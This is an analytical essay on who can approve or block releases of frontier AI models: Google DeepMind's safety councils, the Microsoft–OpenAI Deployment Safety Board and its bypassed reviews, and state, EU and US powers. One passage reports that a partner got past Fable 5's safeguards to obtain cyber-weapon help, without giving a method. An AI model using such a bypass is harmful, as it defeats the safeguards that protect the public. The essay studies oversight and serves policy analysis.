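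The approval rule also leaves out some important decisions. For misuse, such as cyberattacks or help with biological weapons, it covers only releases outside Google. For thresholds concerning AI research and loss of human control, it also covers "high-risk" internal uses, such as automating AI research. In both categories, the governance function does not have to review the safeguards before staff continue training a model. Google DeepMind expects adequate security for the model's weights during development, but it may judge its security adequate because other companies have the same level for similar models.

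An objector at Google DeepMind would find few firm rules to cite. In judging misuse risk, staff may consider the safeguards on other companies' models, so if an equally capable public model has weak protections, Google can conclude that its own release adds little danger. OpenAI allows itself something similar but, unlike Google DeepMind, promises to acknowledge publicly when it formally lowers its requirements. Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments are partly subjective and describes the aim as "balancing safety with innovation". This is a reasonable account of a difficult judgement, but it means that the outcome depends heavily on who decides.

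### How the councils' names disappeared

The first version of the framework, from May 2024, was mostly a plan for defining and testing thresholds. Google DeepMind wrote that if a model reached the warning level before protections were ready, the company would put further deployment or development on hold, or take other steps to make sure that the model did not pass the critical level unprotected. Because of the second option, the company had not promised to stop, but someone worried about a training run could still cite the word "hold" when objecting.

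The February 2025 version of the framework gave the most detail about who decided. When a model reached an alert threshold, "appropriate corporate governance bodies" were to review and approve the response plan. Google DeepMind listed the AGI Safety Council, the RSC and Google's Trust & Safety Compliance Council as examples. The AGI Safety Council was also to review periodically how the company carried out the framework. Before a model at a critical level became generally available, a corporate governance body had to find its safety case adequate.

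Even then, no single council had a guaranteed veto. The three councils were named as examples and joined by "and/or", so the company could choose which to ask. A response plan is also different from a release, so a council might approve a plan for more frequent testing in March and have no formal say when the product team wanted to launch in June.

In September 2025 Google DeepMind extended the reviews to large internal rollouts of models at certain thresholds, as SiliconANGLE (2025) reported. A power limited to public releases does not cover internal use, and the change closed part of that gap. By April 2026 the framework no longer named any council and called the approver of a safety case a "function". The company's list of changes for that version includes a new description of its governance structure, but the framework now gives less information about who governs.

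### A missing power or a missing disclosure?

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has no veto, because the company's framework lets leadership reject its recommendations. It is unclear from Google DeepMind's documents whether the RSC or the AGI Safety Council has one. Either could have a veto under an internal rule that Google has never published, or could be the governance function for some kinds of risk.

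The councils most likely advise and the Launch Review forum decides, though the published evidence is mixed. The phrase "advising and partnering" suggests that the RSC makes recommendations that teams can reject, but the 2025 framework listed it among bodies that might approve a response plan. Ibrahim, King or Legg may well sit on the forum, and could then object there with whatever vote its members have.

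A secret veto could still work, since managers would know about it and take it into account in their plans. But outsiders couldn't tell if an executive ignored it or if Google quietly removed it. A published right is easier to defend, because a company that violates it has to explain itself to employees, journalists and sometimes regulators.

### Who is above the councils

Google reorganised its AI leadership in August 2026. Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and Alphabet, told Google DeepMind's staff about the changes (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026, *The next chapter of our AI momentum*). Koray Kavukcuoglu took charge of Google's AI research and operations. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind and had long been its chief executive, gave up daily management to become its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist.

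Kavukcuoglu is therefore the first executive likely to settle a dispute between a safety council and the Gemini team, and he has strong reasons to release models. According to The Straits Times' *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026), a Bloomberg story, Google was months late with the most powerful version of its flagship model and planned to spend up to $205 billion in 2026 on capital projects to support its AI ambitions.

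Pichai could overrule Kavukcuoglu, and Alphabet's board could overrule or dismiss Pichai. Larry Page and Sergey Brin, Google's founders, together hold a majority of the shareholder votes, so they can choose the board. Brin is also closely involved with Gemini. When asked in June how he divided the work with Kavukcuoglu and Hassabis, he described prodding Kavukcuoglu and the team about whether they were really doing what they should. Fama and Jensen wanted different people to propose and ratify a project, but Brin helps push Gemini along and shares ultimate control over its ratification with Page.

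Some Alphabet directors would hear about general AI risks through the AGI Futures Council, but the council only makes recommendations, and Google's description of it concerns long-term questions more than individual launches. OpenAI's board-level safety committee has the power to halt releases, and Google has published no equivalent. Alphabet's board could stop a model using its ordinary authority over the company, if someone told the directors there was a reason to.

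Another change may have left the councils less well informed. In early September 2026 Google was moving an AI responsibility team of about 90 people from DeepMind to its global affairs organisation, which handles lobbying and public policy, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026). Some staff worried that the team would become less independent and less able to identify risks in new models. King, one of the RSC's two chairs, was DeepMind's vice president for responsibility in February, so the move could have changed who King reports to.

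Moving the team out of DeepMind also gives it some protection in disputes with the people building Gemini, because it no longer depends on them for its budget and promotions. But global affairs has its own interest in how Google looks to governments. The Naval Reactors director is better protected, because neither the Navy nor the Department of Energy can dismiss the director without the other.

### The failed attempt at independence

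DeepMind once tried to change its legal structure to limit Google's authority over it. Google bought the London laboratory in 2014 and reportedly agreed to set up an ethics board as part of the deal, but never published the board's membership. For years afterwards, DeepMind's leaders negotiated for more autonomy. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that the talks had failed and that Hassabis had told staff the month before.

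DeepMind's founders had considered, among other ideas, a legal structure like those nonprofit groups use, because they thought a single corporation should not control AI as powerful as the kind they hoped to build. Google did not agree to this structure. Staff learned that an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review the laboratory's work instead.

DeepMind replied to the report that it had explored different structures within Alphabet over the years, and that it had both operational autonomy and Alphabet's full support. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, it was claiming real authority but not formal authority. This claim may well have been accurate in 2021, when DeepMind was mainly a research laboratory and its managers knew far more about its projects than Google's did. But in 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its Google Brain laboratory and made the combined group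 responsible for its flagship model. The reorganisation of August 2026 moved daily control from Hassabis to an executive at Google's headquarters in California.

The talks show that Google could refuse to give up its formal authority even when asked by the founders of a laboratory it badly wanted to keep. A council inside that laboratory has less bargaining power than the founders had, and Google can take back any veto the council holds. No release was at stake in the talks, so they are not evidence that Google has ever overruled a safety council.

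### The late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the document in which developers usually summarise a model's tests and limitations. Within days, people could use the model for free. Google published a six-page card on 16 April, and critics complained that it contained very little about dangerous capabilities. It published a longer version in late April.

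The longer card reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had crossed the alert threshold for cyberattacks, although Google judged that it had not reached the critical level. Outsiders would have wanted to know this earlier. In response, the company was testing more often and speeding up work on safeguards. Under the framework at the time, one or more governance bodies should have approved that plan, but the public did not learn which ones did, or whether they did so before people started using the model.

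Google defended the delay by saying that the March release was experimental. Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on Gemini, told TechCrunch that the company had already tested the model for safety and would publish a card when it became generally available. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking commitments it made at an international AI summit in Seoul in 2024. The company answered that it was meeting those commitments and that outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had examined its models.

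Google's distinction had some basis, since companies do use early releases to find problems. But Google alone decided when a model that anyone could use stopped being experimental. The February 2025 framework had the same weakness, because it tied approval of a safety case to general availability. The current version is stricter because it ties approval to any external deployment.

Google also reported sooner on its next major model, Gemini 3, publishing its evaluation with the launch. It gave the AI Security Institute early access and obtained assessments from independent testers such as Apollo Research. The critics may have influenced this, though new laws were also pushing companies towards disclosure.

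### The two-week wait for Gemini 4 Argon

On 30 September 2026 Google announced Gemini 4 Argon but kept it from the general public, according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Kavukcuoglu (2026) promised a wider rollout soon in the announcement, *Gemini 4 Argon*. On 13 October he announced access for developers, businesses, scientists and consumers.

The framework allows a staged release like this. The governance function can let a small group of trusted testers use a model before the company has finished its full capability assessment, if it finds the remaining risk of that limited release acceptable. The company must then complete the full assessment before a general release. So a safety body may have caused the 13-day gap between the announcements by refusing to approve a wider launch until staff had finished their tests or improved the safeguards.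 Kavukcuoglu's team could just as well have planned two stages all along, with no objection from anyone. Given how late Google already was, even a short wait was some disadvantage, but the company could still offer the model to selected users in the meantime.

Outsiders learned far more about the model than about the decision. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has more than 90 pages, covering weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, loss of control and independent outside testing. It reports that AI was automating some parts of Google's AI research but had not significantly accelerated the research from end to end. That judgement matters for any council because a finding of substantial acceleration could have put the model at a critical level and triggered a safety case.

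On the day of Argon's general release, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) also explained Google's approach to the model's safety and security. Such disclosures let outside experts question Google's technical case for releasing Argon. To judge whether the RSC or the AGI Safety Council could have stopped the release, they would also need records showing who reviewed the safety assessment, whether anyone objected, and who decided on 13 October that the remaining risk was acceptable.

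## What could the Microsoft–OpenAI Deployment Safety Board block?

The Deployment Safety Board (DSB) had formal authority to stop both Microsoft and OpenAI from releasing a model above an agreed level of capability, but Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on users in India in late 2022 without the board's approval. OpenAI's former chief technology officer has also testified that Sam Altman wrongly told her another model did not need to go to the board. The companies have not announced that they closed the DSB, but it has no visible role in their current arrangements.

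### What the companies have published

Microsoft has been OpenAI's partner since 2019 and has built OpenAI's models into products such as Bing, so either company could release the same model to the public. The fullest official descriptions of the DSB come from October 2023, when both companies wrote to the British government before a summit on AI safety. OpenAI (2023) stated that the board "approves" decisions by either company to deploy models above a certain threshold. Microsoft called the arrangement a review process and did not describe a vote or veto.

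| Question | Published answer |
| --- | --- |
| When did it start? | Microsoft dates its processes to 2021 |
| Which decisions did it cover? | The first release or later deployment of models above jointly defined capability thresholds |
| Did it cover training? | No |
| Where were the thresholds? | No published answer |
| How many members did each company appoint, and how did they vote? | No published answer |
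| What did a refusal mean? | By implication, no deployment, but with no stated penalty or appeal |

Staff at both companies prepared files for the board on how they had identified, measured and reduced a model's risks. The files covered adversarial testing, in which people try to make a model misbehave, and outside evaluations where appropriate. The board also considered alignment.

OpenAI described GPT-4 as the first deployment eligible for the board's review. It had launched ChatGPT on an older model in November 2022, setting off the commercial race in AI. That launch was therefore presumably below the threshold for review and did not need the board's consent.

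Without the voting rule, we can't tell whether either company could have blocked the other's releases. If each company had half the votes and a release needed a majority, either company's members could have held up the other's product by voting together. If one company had more votes, it could have approved its own releases over the other's objection. The companies' original contract, which became public as a trial exhibit, does not settle the question because it dates from 2019, two years before the board's processes existed, according to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026).

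OpenAI told a group of senators in July 2024 that the DSB approved deployments above a threshold. Eight days later, Senator Warren and Representative Trahan (2024) wrote to Altman to ask what the threshold was and how the board made decisions. They also asked for a flowchart showing who could veto a release and when someone else could overrule the veto.

Neither company's statement identifies anyone with authority over the board. The two chief executives could presumably have overruled it together, since their companies had created it. Either one acting alone would have risked a quarrel with his company's most important partner, which may have deterred him more than any rule.

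### GPT-4 in India

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. In between, outside experts tested it for dangers such as helping users with weapons and cyberattacks.

During those months Microsoft was testing a new version of Bing in India. Fortune (2023) reported that some users there met a chatbot called Sydney well before the new Bing's public launch in February 2023. One complained on a Microsoft support forum in November 2022 that it was misbehaving. Sydney became famous the following February, when it told a New York Times columnist that it loved him and that he was not happily married.

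Asked then about the early encounters, Microsoft told Semafor it had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, based on "earlier models". That may well have been true of 2020, when GPT-4 did not exist, but the statement did not cover what Microsoft was running there two years later.

The allegation about the safety board became public in June 2024, when Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times he had heard that Microsoft started the Indian test without the board's approval. He said the board learned of the test from reports of Bing's strange behaviour and did nothing to prevent a wider release. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that week that Microsoft denied the allegation. A Microsoft spokesman said the tests in India had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model.

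Microsoft then reversed its position and told the newspaper that some small tests of Bing had mixed in results from an early version of what became GPT-4. Microsoft acknowledged that the DSB had not reviewed these tests beforehand, though the board approved them later.

Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety policy at OpenAI, testified in 2026 that the deployment in India came before the DSB's review, according to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. She was testifying in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit, which accused OpenAI, Altman and Microsoft of betraying OpenAI's nonprofit mission. Her testimony and Microsoft's admission leave little doubt that the deployment came first, but it is less clear how many people used the model or whether anyone at OpenAI had agreed to the test.

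Microsoft's staff may have thought that a small experiment did not count as a deployment. Google made a similar argument in 2025 when it called Gemini 2.5 Pro experimental, although anyone could use it. The argument is weak in Microsoft's case, because the companies had agreed to review models before their "first release", and members of the public were receiving the model's answers.

The later approval did little good because people had already used the model. Microsoft also left out the Indian test when it described Bing Chat's launch to the British government in October 2023. It instead described repeated rounds of adversarial testing before a limited preview, and measures such as capping conversation length.

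### Three disputed features

OpenAI's nonprofit board also had difficulty finding out what the DSB had approved. In the winter of 2022, Altman told the directors that the DSB had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises reporting by Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal.

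The DSB may have rejected the other two features, may still have been considering them, or may never have received them. If release required the DSB's approval, both should have waited in any of these cases. But directors who believed that the DSB had approved all three would have had no reason to ask why the company was going ahead.

Altman, who attended the directors' meetings, also did not tell them about the Indian test, although it was a failure in the company's most formal safety process. Hagey reported that they found out when an OpenAI employee stopped one of them on the way out of a board meeting.

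In a May 2024 podcast covered by Fortune (2024), Toner complained more broadly that Altman had several times given the directors inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so they could not tell how well those processes worked. She was also unimpressed by the processes themselves. Lopatto (2026), covering the Musk trial for The Verge, quoted her deposition as saying that the safety board's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time. Toner compared building AI models to alchemy, and one consequence is that nobody has a settled way to test them for safety. Even a board that saw every model on time would have lacked a good way to judge whether it was safe.

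OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, responded to Toner in 2024 by citing the law firm's review of Altman's dismissal, which found that product safety concerns had not caused it. That finding covers the directors' reasons but does not establish whether Altman had accurately described the approvals to them.

### Did GPT-4 Turbo need approval?

In a video deposition shown in court in May 2026, Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer until 2024, said Altman had told her that the legal department thought a new model did not need to go through the DSB. She then checked with Jason Kwon, who ran the legal department at the time. When a lawyer asked whether Altman had told her the truth, she said no.

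According to Futurism's *Under Oath*, Murati testified that Altman had wrongly said the lawyers had cleared the model to bypass the board. *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her* cites the New Yorker in identifying the model as GPT-4 Turbo. Murati described the conversation with Altman under oath, but the identity of the model comes from the press.

OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo on 6 November 2023, eleven days before the nonprofit's directors dismissed Altman. It was cheaper than GPT-4 and could take in much longer documents. A lawyer could reasonably have argued that it was a variant of a model the DSB had already approved, but another could have replied that handling far more material at lower cost let it do things GPT-4 could not, and that the DSB existed to judge such cases.

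Altman also testified. Musk's lawyers used the statements of Murati, Toner and Ilya Sutskever to attack his credibility, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026), while Altman portrayed Musk as someone who had wanted to control OpenAI and profit from it. Neither argument settles what Altman believed when he spoke to Murati. He might have misunderstood a lawyer's remark or relied on someone other than Kwon, and Murati called her criticism of him "completely management related". But even if he had honestly misunderstood, the model would have been released without the DSB's review if Murati had not checked.

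### How a release can bypass an approval right

A board with approval rights can stop a release only if someone asks for its approval, or if someone else notices that nobody did. The DSB seems to have depended on Microsoft and OpenAI to do both.

The DSB's difficulty in India was finding out about the test. OpenAI's policy in 2023 was to share the weights of its most powerful models only with Microsoft, so Microsoft could run a model on its own servers without asking OpenAI to switch it on. The DSB has no known inspectors or access to Microsoft's systems, and if Kokotajlo is right, it learned of the test from the public. The director of Naval Reactors is much better placed to find out about a violation, because people who report to the director would be present if a crew started a new reactor early.

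The incentives can be put in a simple inequality. Suppose that waiting for approval costs a product team *D*, that someone detects an unapproved release with probability *p*, and that the team then pays a penalty *F*. A team that cares only about its own costs will seek approval only if

*p*·*F* ≥ *D*

If a month's delay costs $10 million and the chance of detection is one in five, the penalty must be at least $50 million to deter a team from skipping approval. The only known consequence of the Indian test was that the DSB then approved it. Without a penalty, a team has no selfish reason to wait, even if it is certain to be caught. People at Microsoft and OpenAI also had consciences and reputations, but an approval right should not have to depend on them.

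The dispute over GPT-4 Turbo was about scope. A threshold based on capability is harder to apply than one based on, say, price, because someone has to test the model to know whether it meets the threshold. Microsoft said the DSB's review included finding out what a model could do. If a developer wrongly judged a model to be below the threshold, the model would therefore miss the review most likely to reveal the mistake.

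The obvious remedy is to let the safety body decide which models it covers. The DSB apparently lacked this power. OpenAI's own Safety Advisory Group now has it in unclear cases, but can use it only for models it has heard about. Companies could make sure the safety body hears about new models by notifying it of every test on outside users, however small, or by building software that will not serve a new model to the public without a code from the body.

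The case of the three disputed features shows that a review's result also has to reach the people overseeing the company. Toner discovered the discrepancy because she asked for evidence. If the DSB had sent its decisions directly to OpenAI's directors, they would not have had to rely on Altman's description.

### Does the board still exist?

OpenAI's statement to the senators in July 2024 is the last clear sign that the DSB was still operating. By then OpenAI was building up its own safety bodies. In its February 2025 report on its safety commitments, OpenAI said its board's Safety and Security Committee oversaw major releases. The Preparedness Framework that followed in April does not require Microsoft's agreement at any step.

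Microsoft and OpenAI renegotiated their partnership in October 2025, as part of OpenAI's restructuring. The terms OpenAI announced include an independent panel to verify any claim by OpenAI that it has built artificial general intelligence (AGI), an extension of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, and permission for Microsoft to pursue AGI alone or with other partners. The announcement does not list joint approval of releases among the terms that continued or changed. The companies later said the October terms still applied, in a joint statement issued as OpenAI announced new funding and partners.

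Microsoft and OpenAI changed the terms again in April 2026. Microsoft kept its licence but lost its exclusive rights, and OpenAI could now offer its models through rival cloud companies, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Ends Microsoft’s Exclusivity as Musk’s Lawsuit Goes to Trial*. If the DSB still had its old approval right, Microsoft's representatives would help decide when Amazon could start selling a new OpenAI model. Amazon and OpenAI would both have good reason to object.

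The DSB has therefore probably lapsed or been reduced to sharing test results. The companies never published its rules, so a confidential clause could still preserve it.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee now has the power closest to the Deployment Safety Board's. The October 2025 memorandum between OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025) calls for a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right". On its face, this goes further than Delaware's terms, which do not clearly require the committee's consent. But Microsoft has no seat on the committee, so the companies have lost any benefit of having an outsider with its own engineers examine OpenAI's models.

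### How Microsoft decides on releases now

Microsoft can still refuse to put an OpenAI model into its own products. In 2023 it described a separate safety review, after the DSB's, that examined each model as part of a finished product. This kind of review can catch problems that testing the model alone would miss, such as a chatbot that behaves worse as a conversation gets longer, and it lets Microsoft add its own filters. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, co-chaired a Responsible AI Council above the product teams. But a refusal would keep the model out of Microsoft's products only, and OpenAI could release it in ChatGPT the same day.

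Microsoft published a Frontier Governance Framework for its own most capable models in February 2025. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists it among the twelve published company policies of this type. The framework tracks models' advanced autonomy and their ability to help with weapons of mass destruction and offensive cyber operations. Staff run quick tests for early signs of these abilities during development and before deployment. If a model shows any, they examine it in more depth and rate its risk as low, medium, high or critical.

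A model rated high or critical risk needs further safeguards before deployment. Staff must make a written case that the safeguards have reduced the risk to medium or low and that the model's benefits outweigh the remaining risk. The executives in charge of Microsoft's AI governance programme, or their delegates, have the right to approve or refuse deployment. But they are part of management, and the chief executive, Satya Nadella, can presumably overrule or replace them.

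Microsoft also promises to pause development and deployment if it finds a risk that it cannot sufficiently reduce. Unlike Anthropic's current promises to delay, this one does not depend on what competitors are doing. However, the same executives judge what counts as sufficient, and no outside partner has to agree.

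## Who outside a company can overrule its decision to release a model?

The European Commission and the US government can take a model off the market after a company has decided to release it. The Commission has that power under the EU AI Act, and in June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models. California and New York regulate the same companies, but their laws mainly require a developer to publish a safety framework and follow it. Neither state lets an official forbid a release because the model is too dangerous.

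### Enforcing a company's own rules

Suppose a chief executive releases a model after the company's safety official has refused to approve it. Under a law like California's, the state asks whether the company broke its own framework. The release broke the framework if it gave the official an approval right, but not if the official could only advise. The law therefore supports whatever rights the company chose to write down.

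An outside authority with the power to stop a model judges whether the model is too dangerous. It can block the release even if everyone at the company, including the safety official, supported it.

| Power | Can it stop a release? | Effect on the company's safety body |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | No | Supports rights written into the framework, and protects safety staff who report dangers |
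| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | No, but developers must file paperwork before operating | Supports rights written into the framework |
| EU AI Act | Yes, within the EU | Bypasses it, though a voluntary code strengthens it |
| US voluntary testing framework | Not on paper | May give it more evidence |
| US export controls | Yes, if access to a model counts as an export | Bypasses it |

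### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which the law defines roughly as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

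California's SB 53 requires a company's framework to describe how the company reviews its safeguards when it decides to release a model or use it extensively internally. The company must also send the state's emergency office a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. The law therefore covers internal use, which many company safety bodies have no clear authority over.

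SB 53 does not require a named safety official. A developer must describe its "internal governance practices", but can leave every decision to the chief executive. It can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

Companies can also partly choose which of their promises are legally binding. OpenAI wrote a separate document to meet its obligations in California and the EU, and Anthropic published a compliance framework for California in December 2025, in addition to its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. If a promise appears only in a voluntary policy, breaking it might not violate the legal duty to follow the compliance framework. The company could still be liable for a materially false statement about how it manages catastrophic risk, unless it made the statement reasonably and in good faith.

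Under SB 53, California's attorney general can seek a fine of up to $1 million for each violation. If a month's delay costs a developer $10 million, as in the earlier example, a single fine would not deter the developer even if it were certain to be caught, though bad publicity might. SB 53 provides only for a fine, but the attorney general could perhaps seek an injunction under California's general law on unfair competition.

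The law's protection for employees is more useful to a safety official who objects. It covers staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer can't punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public resulting from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports and share those reports with their directors at least quarterly.

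An official overruled by the chief executive can therefore take the disagreement to the state attorney general. SB 53 protects the official's report but does not protect the official's power over the release, which can go ahead while the attorney general reviews the complaint.

The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies much of California's SB 53, including the duty to comply with a published framework, but is stricter in some ways. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

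A large developer also needs a current disclosure statement on file with a new state office before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in New York. The statement mostly covers the company's ownership, addresses and contacts, so the requirement is closer to registration than to licensing. The developer must name three people to answer the government's questions, none of whom needs any authority over releases. The act doesn't protect employees who object, so they would have to rely on New York's general whistleblower law.

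The bill New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have banned the deployment of a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and let the attorney general seek an injunction. A court could then have stopped a release even if the company's framework allowed it. The final version has neither provision.

Both state laws also face federal opposition. In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order intended to pre-empt or penalise state AI rules he considered burdensome. The order can't repeal a state law by itself, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) expected states to challenge any concrete steps to carry it out.

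### What the European Commission can order

The EU AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model carries this risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers of these models have had to assess and reduce such risks since 2 August 2025. Under the act's timetable, the Commission could enforce the rules from 2 August 2026. Models on the European market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

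The Commission acts through its AI Office. A case could go through these steps:

1. The office demands documents and information from the developer, perhaps after an alert from the act's panel of independent scientists.
2. If the answers are inadequate, or the office needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so. The developer has to give them access.
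3. The Commission can discuss remedies with the developer and make any commitments it offers binding.
4. The Commission can require the developer to comply with the act, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

Restriction limits the model's availability. Withdrawal stops further supply, and recall extends to copies or services that customers already have.

Under the act, the last step is a "request", but a developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the maximum would be $600 million. Even a one-in-five chance of paying that would mean an expected cost of $120 million, far more than the cost of a month's delay in the earlier example.

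Developers do not need the European Commission's approval before release, so a model goes on sale unless the Commission intervenes. By the time the Commission has gathered evidence and heard from the developer, European businesses may depend on the model, which makes stopping it disruptive, as in Aghion and Tirole's contingent delegation. The Commission's powers cover only the European market, so the developer could keep selling the model elsewhere.

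The Commission can use these powers without consulting the company's safety body. A safety official might still benefit if the AI Office demanded internal documents and found a written objection that the chief executive had ignored.

### Responsibility for risk under the Code of Practice

The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the act. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have all signed it. Its chapter on safety and security asks signatories to define who is responsible for systemic risk at every level of the company. A signatory can meet that requirement by assigning four jobs:

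- A board committee or a suitable independent body oversees how the company manages risk.
- The executives in charge of research and products manage the risks that their own work creates.
- Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors that work, and may not also run research or product development.
- An internal auditor or someone similar checks whether the system is adequate and reports to the board or an independent body.

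This is close to Fama and Jensen's separation of management from control. Anthropic's choice of its chief science officer as Responsible Scaling Officer fits that separation poorly, unless a different executive does the monitoring. The code also calls for giving the people in these jobs enough staff, money, information and computing power, and it prohibits retaliation against workers who report systemic risks to the authorities.

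Signatories to the code promise to develop or release a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. The chief executive could make that judgment, and the code does not give the monitoring executive a veto over it. But a company must tell the AI Office in writing how it divides responsibilities, so the Commission may know who approves safety cases at Google DeepMind, even though the public does not.

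Of all the outside rules, the code does the most to strengthen a company's safety body before a dispute begins. Companies can leave it, but they would then have to satisfy the Commission another way.

### The voluntary framework in Washington

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It told several agencies to develop classified tests of AI models' cyber abilities and a voluntary framework for examining the strongest models. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered. A developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners.

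The order states that it does not authorise a mandatory licensing or preclearance requirement. Under its terms, a developer can decline to take part, or release its model after the 30 days whatever the government finds. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that the voluntary design could leave gaps if major developers refused to participate or the review was too short to identify the risks.

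This arrangement could help a safety body, because the government can share its assessments with developers, and the agency's experts may find a dangerous ability that the company's staff missed. But the order does not require the government to give its findings to the safety official or the board.

The administration completed the framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In September, it agreed to produce related documents after a nonprofit sued for them, but it then declined to release key ones, according to The Information's November report, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Adam Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know which models the framework covered, who had access to it, or whether it prevented companies from sharing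 models with foreign governments. Such a restriction could directly affect safety testing, since Anthropic has relied on the UK's AI Security Institute to test its safeguards before a launch.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June, ten days after the order disclaimed licensing, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals worldwide, including the company's own foreign employees. The two models were already on sale and were Anthropic's most powerful at the time. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone within hours.

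The two sides disagreed about the danger. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said a trusted partner had shown how to get past Fable's safeguards and obtain help with a cyber weapon. Sacks said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or pull the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described a narrow technique that had found a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities. The company said other public models could find them too, and that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially halt new releases.

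Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it now needs a licence to export something. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public consultation, and the department can send the letter privately. Commerce had earlier used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Rozenshtein called this letter the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

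The order's legal basis was uncertain. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* noted that Commerce cited a rule on military-intelligence users from certain countries, including Russia and China, but applied the order to foreigners from every country. Commerce could treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. But Fable's users receive only answers, not the model's weights or code, and the department had traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

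The government's best reply is that users can extract some of a model's abilities by asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Harvard Law Review found this argument weak because people can also reconstruct source code from ordinary software, and the rules do not treat giving that software to a foreigner in the United States as an export. A company challenged the order in court on 23 June, but Commerce lifted the controls a week later.

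On 26 June Commerce allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day. The conditions included proactively detecting and addressing security risks, according to a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that DW described. Anthropic had also agreed to work with the government on protocols for releasing the models.

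Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer had presumably approved the release under the company's policy, and Commerce overruled that decision without giving the officer a formal role. The ban on foreign employees could even have hurt safety work because, as Rozenshtein pointed out, such a control might keep some of the researchers needed to fix the problem from using the models.

A power like this could still help a safety official indirectly. Someone arguing for another month of tests can now point out that the government might shut the model down if it is released too early. This is a commercial argument, though, and works only for dangers the government cares about.

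### Did the voluntary framework become a licence?

OpenAI's next launch suggests that other developers took notice. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, after the government asked it to delay its planned open launch. RANE (2026), a risk analysis firm, quoted OpenAI as saying that this kind of access process should not become the long-term default. The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July.

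Conner argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the framework is voluntary in name only, because companies have seen what happened to Anthropic. The think tank is critical of the administration, but the GPT-5.6 case supports much of the argument. OpenAI's managers wanted a general release, but the government asked them to wait and they did so until it agreed, which in practice gave the government a right of approval.

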